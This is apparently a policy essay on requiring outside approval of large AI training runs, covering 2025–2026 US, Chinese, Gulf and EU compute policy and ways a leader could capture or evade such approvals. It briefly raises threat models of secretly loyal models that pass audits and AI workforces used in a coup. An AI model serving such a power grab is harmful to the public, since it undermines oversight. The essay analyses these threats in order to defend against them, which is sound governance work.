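In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national project to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data in one platform. Scientists would use the platform to train large models and run AI agents. The department had 270 days to try to show a first working version.

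The Genesis order requires strict vetting of the platform's users but does not require approval of each run. A political appointee may oversee daily operations, and the annual progress report goes to the president.

The Energy Department's laboratories already review large jobs in another program, called INCITE. Scientists apply in early summer for time on the biggest supercomputers, outside experts judge the proposals on scientific merit and how well the code will run, and the winners start work the following January. The department could also ask who will control the finished model, but a six-month process would be too slow for an AI project built for speed.

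### From permits to models

In December 2025 Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls Biden's AI policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applied the same approach to the most capable models. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. The order bars reading this part as authority for a mandatory license or advance approval to develop or release a model. Congress could still create such a requirement, but the administration has made clear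 that it doesn't want one.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that mostly changes the government's vocabulary, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. He and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

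- Technical controls monitor what models can do during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord involves an outside evaluator and non-executive board members, whom a joint-approval rule would also need. But the companies didn't agree to get their consent before a run. The controls also focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and unintended hacking, so a secretly loyal model could pass every audit. A company could turn the arrangement into joint approval by giving the evaluator and these board members a vote on large runs.

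The government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026).

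Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reported that the group has 120 days to write about AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role, so its deadline is at the start of February 2027.

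Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* observed that the administration isn't presenting the Force as a conventional regulator. If the Force did start approving runs, it would be unlikely to restrain the president, because all four officials owe their posts to him. Any panel with a single appointer has this weakness, though the Force could still restrain a reckless company.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which will be the main contact for Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before opening AI investigations or seeking charges. This may prevent duplicated work, but it also gives senior appointees early warning of a case that might embarrass the president.

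### China, the Gulf and Europe

In 2022, China began its "East Data, West Computing" program, which uses eight national hubs to move computing toward regions with cheap land and power. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment before launch. This requirement doesn't cover models that an organization develops and uses only internally, so a Chinese ministry could train and run a private AI workforce without an assessment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. Relying on domestic chips protects the data centers from American export controls, but it also means no foreign supplier could refuse to renew a license on the chips.

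Large AI sites in the Gulf depend on the American government's consent. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI and its partners. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the state's investment fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. Both G42 and Humain need American licenses to import advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed each to buy up to 35,000 chips of a recent Nvidia model, subject to security and reporting conditions. The American government can use these licenses to limit how fast the sites grow, but they don't give it a vote on each computing run.

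The European Union wants up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips, funded with public and private money. National governments and companies would share ownership, so no single leader would appoint everyone in charge. Outside experts already judge applications for large amounts of computing time on the EU's public supercomputers, though the AI Act doesn't require permission to begin training. Europe would probably find joint approval easier to adopt than the others would, but it has less computing to apply it to.

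| National effort | What it provides | Outside approval of each large run |
|---|---|---|
| US permitting order | Faster construction, land and financing | None |
| Genesis Mission | Shared computing for science | None in the order, though it requires vetting of users |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary early access for government testers | None |
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
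| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination and a report | None |
| China's computing hubs | Large sites in regions with cheap power | None known, though some public services need an assessment |
| Gulf campuses | American chips, local land and energy | None, though chip imports need US licenses |
| EU gigafactories | Jointly funded clusters | None planned, though the AI Act imposes other duties |

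### What three days would cost

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that a 1-gigawatt AI site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's own products. Spreading the lower figure evenly over five years gives:

$50 billion ÷ 5 ÷ 365 ≈ $27 million a day

If the chips sat idle during a three-day review of a 90-day run that uses the whole site, the delay would waste about $82 million of capital, or 3.3% of the $2.5 billion that the site costs over 90 days. With Huang's higher figure, the waste would be $99 million.

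Joint approval doesn't have to leave the chips idle, because the approvers can review the plan while engineers prepare the data and the site finishes its previous job or serves customers. Only one check has to wait until the end, when software confirms that the job matches the one the approvers signed. The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Idle time | Cost at $50 billion per site |
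|---|---|---|
| Chips wait for the whole review | 3 days | $82 million |
| Review during preparation, with a final one-hour check | 1 hour | $1.1 million |
| The same, but one request in ten fails and then wastes a day | 3.4 hours on average | $3.9 million |
| Chips stop for a day at each of 12 weekly renewals | 12 days | $329 million |

Scheduling renewals well saves far more time than rushing the approvers. A cluster that stopped for every renewal would lose four times as much time as one that waited through the whole initial review. Approvers should therefore decide on each renewal before the old permission expires.

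Parallel review requires the developer to settle its plan several days before the run starts, so a researcher who finds a better mix of training data the evening before would have to leave it out or seek approval again. Approvers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to a range of harmless changes, but they would still need to review any change in who controls the model.

A legislator or an allied government could also take weeks rather than three days to approve a run, and 21 days of idle chips would cost $575 million. The calculation also leaves out the owner's lost profits, which may exceed the cost of the hardware. But a developer that knows the review will take three weeks can avoid these costs by applying three weeks earlier.

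Faster construction saves much more time than reviews would take. If the permitting order brought a 1-gigawatt site into service six months sooner, the owner would gain about as much computing time as 60 three-day reviews would lose, even if the chips sat idle during every review. A government could therefore keep most of the speed it wants and still require approval for large runs.

### The case for hurrying

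A developer may worry most about its rivals. An approval rule that applied only in the United States would slow American projects without slowing Chinese ones. If China's government were first to get AI that could break into almost any network, American approvers might have protected their democracy from its own leaders but left it exposed to a foreign government. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "The risk of not being first is high." On November 20, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

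A short delay matters less than this argument suggests. Clusters are growing 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms are halving the computing needed every eight months. At those rates, a three-day delay leaves a project with about 1.6% less effective computing. That could matter if two countries were tied, but a country with a lead of several months would still be well ahead. A country that has to skip all review to stay ahead has a lead of only days, which it could also lose to one long power outage.

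Defense is a stronger reason for speed. During a cyberattack, officials may need 50,000 copies of a model searching for flaws within minutes, so a three-day review would come too late. Approvers could permit defensive work in advance and review how officials used that permission the next day. The permission would have to specify who may instruct the models, or a leader could describe almost anything as defense.

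Delay could also lead to more deaths. The White House claimed in a fact sheet that under the Genesis Mission, research that once took years could take weeks or months, according to NEI Magazine's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive*. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI led to a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each day of delay would result in about 2,700 more deaths, and three days would result in about 8,000.

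The need for new medical treatments is a serious objection to careless delay in approving runs. The objection applies in full only if the review delays the treatment, and clinical trials alone usually take years. If approvers review the run while the developer prepares it, the treatment needn't arrive any later. A rule that left medical projects waiting because an approver was on vacation would be much harder to defend.

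Urgency also makes secrecy easier to justify. A chief executive or president who wants to avoid questions can point to a foreign rival, and people outside the project may not be able to tell whether the threat is real. When the official in Forethought's story replaced his researchers with AI, his colleagues could easily have assumed he did it for efficiency.

### One project, several or a shared one

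Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments not to combine AI development in one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. They worry about exclusive access because a single project would leave no similar company or agency to notice or resist if its leaders misused their AI.

If a government does centralize, they want it to build protection against coups into the plans from the start. Their wider advice suggests this would mean giving several independent groups access to the project's capabilities and having technically competent overseers work for the legislature as well as the executive. The armed forces would also buy AI from more than one supplier, and no one person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

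Others think several private projects would be more dangerous than one national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually take charge of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thought this would protect the work better from Chinese spies and establish a clear chain of command, and that a secure lead would leave time for safety work. He also feared that private chief executives might otherwise become powerful enough to overthrow the government. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

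Suppose each project's leader has a 5% chance of attempting a power grab. With five separate projects, the chance of at least one attempt is 23%. This favors having a single project if a fifth of the computing is enough to succeed. But five projects could be safer if the other four would detect and resist the attempt. Which is safer depends on how far ahead the leading project is and whether its rivals would help the public or just protect themselves.

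Joint approval is easier to organize and more necessary in a central project. One panel could see all the largest runs, and developers couldn't look for a more lenient one. But if a president took control of the panel, there would be no other large project to resist him. A government that centralized AI to save time, and left out the panel to save a little more, would have neither rival projects nor joint approval to guard against a power grab.

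Several countries could also build AI together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a worldwide ban on developing the most advanced AI anywhere except in a Multinational AGI Consortium. No single national leader would control the consortium, but its own managers could become very powerful. The plan would also need China and the United States to accept the ban, and each to believe that the other was obeying it.

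Intelsat, an international satellite organization founded in 1964, is a more modest model. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. A similar rule might persuade a leading country to share control of an AI project, because that country would keep a veto.

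Shared votes offer little protection if the host country can seize the equipment. If every chip were on its territory, it could send in soldiers and ignore the other members. A multinational project would therefore need sites in several countries, or on-chip licenses that every member must sign. US policy may be moving away from foreign sites. In his November 20 remarks, Trump said the government wouldn't let US companies build data centers abroad. The White House didn't explain how a ban would work, and Trump said he hadn't discussed it with his cabinet.

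### Calls to slow down

In 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to pace new models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, Hindustan Times reported. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The developers had paused training and the employees had written their letter that summer.

In late November, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published how much its models had improved at predicting text and proposed the figure as a measure of pace. If rivals agreed to slow down and could check each other's progress, waiting for approval would put each of them at less of a disadvantage. But an agreement on speed would not settle who directs the models. Even if five companies' progress were measured perfectly, one of their chief executives could still train a model to obey him.

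### A vote against a building

Public opposition to data centers has been much stronger at the polls. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favored new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some measures banned new sites, while others capped their power use, paused new projects for 180 days or required public consent. Bans won 76% of the vote in Urbana, Ohio, and 77% in nearby Hubbard, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

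Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, water and land, and many wanted a say in what companies build near them. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which suggests that a project needing local consent can meet a lot of independent opposition. The Vanguard USA, citing Tom's Hardware, reported more than 500 local moratoria. Trump advised communities to bargain with the companies and take their money, saying they have "plenty" of it.

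Local voters can stop a data center from being built, but they can't veto what runs in one. A developer whose site is rejected can train the same model somewhere else. Voters who approve a site aren't asked again when the owner retrains a model or gives it to a new customer, and the town may never learn that either has happened.

Even a strict local limit can leave room for a large AI workforce. Many of the November measures set a 25-megawatt cap. Cooling and other overhead leave about 19 megawatts of that for computing, enough for roughly 14,000 H100 chips with their servers and network. If each chip can run ten copies of a model, as in the earlier example, one site under the cap could run about 140,000 copies.

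The federal government may be able to avoid local opposition by using its own land. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reported that the administration had promoted sites on public land partly for this purpose, and that Democrats, who will control Congress from January 2027, were preparing bills to ban data centers there. Saxena's *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (2026) reported that telecom executives have asked for national permitting rules that override the states'. Both sides are arguing about where to build data centers, and a ban on federal sites would not restrict what owners run on existing clusters.

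Local bans could make computing power more concentrated. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and National Law Review expects existing sites to face less competition as new ones become harder to build. A company with several large clusters would then have fewer rivals able to match its computing power, so anyone inside it plotting to seize power would have less to fear from them.

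## Could a determined leader override or capture the controls?

Joint approval would have to work against both chief executives and heads of government. A chief executive may own the chips but has to obey the courts, so approvers from outside the company whose decisions are legally binding should stop most chief executives. A head of government commands the police and may be able to change the law, and could eventually override almost any group of approvers. It therefore matters how long that would take and who would notice.

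The table compares the main routes, with the United States in mind.

| Route | Chief executive | Head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the approvers | Easy for staff and paid auditors, illegal for outsiders appointed by law | Easy for officials he appoints, hard for judges and opposition legislators |
| Change the rule | Immediate for a company policy, slow for a law | Immediate for an executive order, but a law needs Congress |
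| Order people to comply | Staff can quit, and courts can overrule him | Can threaten prosecution, though courts may block him |
| Take physical control | Often has it already | Can send police or troops |
| Use other computing | Older chips or sites abroad | Military clusters, or a company willing to help |

### Approvers who depend on the boss

Boeing's experience shows that a company can weaken approvers who are its own employees without dismissing them. The Federal Aviation Administration let selected Boeing staff certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf, including the 737 MAX. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, according to a congressional investigation. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people, and the investigators blamed weak oversight among other failures.

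Panel members from outside the developer are harder to pressure, but one who hopes to work there later may still go easy on it. Banning members from working for developers for several years after they serve would help. A chief executive could also try to change the law. In 2025 AI investors and executives committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that favors light regulation. But lobbying is slow and fairly public. A chief executive in a hurry would have to start the run illegally, and a court could then order him to stop and send officers to enforce the order. The court could stop him only if somebody discovered the run and the government wasn't on his side.

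A president has more ways to remove an approver. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but didn't reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Fixed terms protect approvers only if courts enforce them promptly, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

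An executive order gives approvers even less protection. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order that required companies to report large training runs.

On-chip licenses would make it harder to run a seized cluster, because soldiers who took the building would still lack the signatures needed to run the chips. But police could threaten the people who hold the keys, and a forced signature would work as well as a willing one. An approver in another country would be much safer from arrest. The president could also avoid the panel by using military clusters, unless the law covers the government's own chips.

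### What a president can order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a president the most direct legal power over private computing. He can order companies to accept defense contracts and complete them before other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A president could plausibly use the Act to make a private cluster run a government job first.

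Courts have read this power broadly. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that even informal government requests for priority could excuse a manufacturer's late deliveries to an airline. No court appears to have decided whether a president can use the Act to make an AI developer remove restrictions from a model.

Seizing a company's property is harder to justify. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he needed authority from Congress, and he returned the mills. Congress could build on this ruling by stating in a joint-approval law that no order under the Defense Production Act replaces the approvers' consent. Courts give a president the least freedom when he directly defies Congress, as he would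 by ignoring that provision.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The Supreme Court upheld its use against Iranian assets in 1981. Judges have since found limits, blocking restrictions on TikTok in 2020 and ruling in February 2026 that the Act doesn't authorize tariffs. It would be hard to use against a purely American developer, but a president might try to use it to cut off an approver in an allied country.

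Congress finds it hard to end an emergency once a president has declared one. It originally gave itself the power to do so by a vote of both houses, but the *Chadha* ruling barred it from overruling the executive this way. It now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, so ending an emergency against his wishes takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Trump vetoed one of these resolutions in 2019, and the House failed to override him.

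South Korea's legislature has a stronger position. The president can declare martial law alone, but the constitution requires him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the Assembly. About two and a half hours later, the 190 members (of 300) who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

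The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. It credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted, and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots loyal to Yoon would not have held back, and the Assembly might never have managed to vote.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

A government can also pressure a company by refusing to buy from it and telling others to do the same. The US Defense Department did this to Anthropic in 2026.

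The dispute began in fall 2025, when the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge observed that the second threat would mean the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

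Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. Days later he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

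Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government in late March, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On August 27 she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The law in her case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

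The appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The department had skipped mandatory steps before acting, which the court called a harmless error. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

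Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while the California injunction blocks the wider bans.

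### Refusing a government at a price

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and survived. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. On November 19 Anthropic listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Few companies could risk losing billions in revenue, though, and a smaller one might have given in.

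The department got what it wanted elsewhere despite the refusal. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. One company can keep its model out of a project, but the project can still go ahead if a competitor has a model nearly as good.

The dispute was about how the government could use models, not about who controlled the chips. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department did with Claude, and couldn't change a model or shut it down after delivering it. A company that controlled licenses for the department's chips would have had far more practical power to refuse.

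That extra power would probably have counted against the company in the Washington court. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. An on-chip license would shut down chips on purpose. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether even a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills could now count as a risk. A president could make a similar case against a license issuer, although it would be much weaker if Congress had required the lock.

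The government also has a reasonable argument. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, objects that a critical supplier shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. This is a good reason to give the veto to a panel that includes legislators and judges, rather than leave it to one company's terms of service.

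### Switching off the rivals

A leader could also use joint approval to seize power. Suppose he controls 20% of a country's large clusters and then captures the license issuer. If he lets everyone else's licenses expire, he will control all the working clusters without buying more chips. With weekly licenses, this would take at most a week.

In 2007, Hugo Chávez's government refused to renew the broadcasting license of RCTV, a Venezuelan television network critical of him, after he accused it of supporting a coup attempt against him in 2002. A new state channel took over its frequency. In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Venezuela to restore the license, but Venezuela didn't comply. A president attempting a power grab could likewise shut down the companies best able to resist him and say that he was preventing one.

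Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute. They recommend using these controls only for dangers that justify acting before harm occurs, and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover. They also want every control to have substantive and procedural safeguards. For a license, these could include clear grounds for refusal, written reasons and a right to appeal. Such safeguards work well against an overzealous regulator, but a leader who had captured both the licensing body and the courts could follow every procedure and still get the result he wanted.

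Dividing the power to stop a run would protect rivals better. On a panel that needs five of seven signatures, any three members can block a run by refusing to sign. If a plotter has a 20% chance of capturing each member, as in the earlier example, he has a 15% chance of capturing the three or more he needs to block a rival's run, but only a 0.5% chance of capturing the five or more he needs to approve his own.

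The panel could require five signatures to start a run but let any three members renew it, so stopping it would take five refusals. This would make it harder for a leader to stop rivals' runs, but it would also let three loyalists keep the leader's run going after everyone else had discovered its purpose. A compromise is to let any three members pause one developer's run for three days and require five to extend the pause. Pausing several developers at once should also require five, since three days is long enough for a coup.

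An emergency stop could also apply automatically to every large cluster, including the government's own, unless five members agreed to single one out. A leader then couldn't shut down his rivals' clusters without shutting down his own AI workforce, unless he had secretly found a way around the locks.

### Does a removable safeguard still deter anyone?

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that safeguards could still greatly reduce the risk. This is partly because there are some, such as technically enforced terms of service, that a leader can't remove alone. A leader also needs an excuse to abolish safeguards, which is harder to find when they work efficiently and have a convincing purpose. And some leaders might never think of seizing power if safeguards kept them from seeing a clear opportunity.

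Forethought also argues that powerful people have a selfish reason to support these limits. None of them can be sure of ending up in control, so each should prefer some restraint to the risk of living under a rival with absolute power. If they agree on the rules early, they can keep each other in check.

Watergate fits this argument well, because President Nixon was able to remove the special prosecutor investigating him but made his own position much worse by doing so. In October 1973 he ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor, Archibald Cox. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office before a third official carried out the order. After a public outcry, the administration appointed a new prosecutor within 12 days, and Nixon resigned the following August.

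The Washington court ruled against Anthropic even though the company had plenty of support. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, as did 149 former judges, retired military officers and technology trade groups, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Some of these people had good reason to fear that the government would treat them the same way.

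The speed of the response matters as much as its strength. The table compares how long it took in five cases.

| What the leader did | What resisted him | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Declared martial law in South Korea, 2024 | A vote of the legislature | About 2.5 hours |
| Dismissed the Watergate prosecutor, 1973 | Pressure that led to a new prosecutor | 12 days |
| Banned Anthropic's products, 2026 | A temporary court order | About 4 weeks |
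| Seized US steel mills, 1952 | A Supreme Court ruling | 55 days |
| Took RCTV off the air, 2007 | An international court ruling, never obeyed | 8 years |

These are prominent cases rather than a fair sample, but only the South Korean response would have come in time to stop a weekend coup. A visible attack on the safeguards is therefore a useful warning only if the leader still needs many months to build the AI he wants. If he abolishes the panel a year before his AI workforce is ready, legislators, courts and rival companies have a year to act, but if he waits until it is ready, their opposition may no longer matter to him. The panel would do the most good by refusing the training run that creates such a workforce, or by discovering what the run is for.

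The benefit also depends heavily on how many potential usurpers are opportunists. If eight in ten were, and joint approval deterred half of them, attempts would fall by 40% even if the rule never stopped a determined plotter. These proportions are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. People who reach the top of a government or a giant company may be unusually determined, which would make the benefit smaller.

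### Slow erosion and sudden emergencies

Forethought's reply is weaker against a leader who removes the safeguard so gradually that no single step looks like a coup. In 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. Fidesz changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges and enlarged their court from 11 to 15 members. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The European Union's highest court ruled against the early retirements in 2012, but many of the judges never got their old positions back.

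A president could weaken an approval panel in the same way. He might leave seats empty, raise the compute threshold, exempt defense projects and lengthen each license from a week to a year. Each change would have an innocent explanation, but publishing how many large runs the panel reviewed and how many it refused would help outsiders notice the trend. The law could also keep the quorum at five even when there are vacancies, so that leaving seats empty would delay the president's own runs. But his opponents could then stop all large runs by blocking new appointments.

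In a declared emergency, a leader can openly ask for an exemption from joint approval, and even people who distrust him may agree. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force against those responsible, with only one vote against. Presidents relied on it for more than two decades, including to fight groups that didn't exist in 2001. An exemption granted during a major cyberattack could last just as long.

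Under *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can't give itself the power South Korea's legislature has to end an emergency by majority vote. But it could write the joint-approval law so that any emergency exemption expires after a week unless Congress extends it. The president would then need a vote in Congress to keep the exemption, and opponents wouldn't need two-thirds of each house to override a veto and end it.
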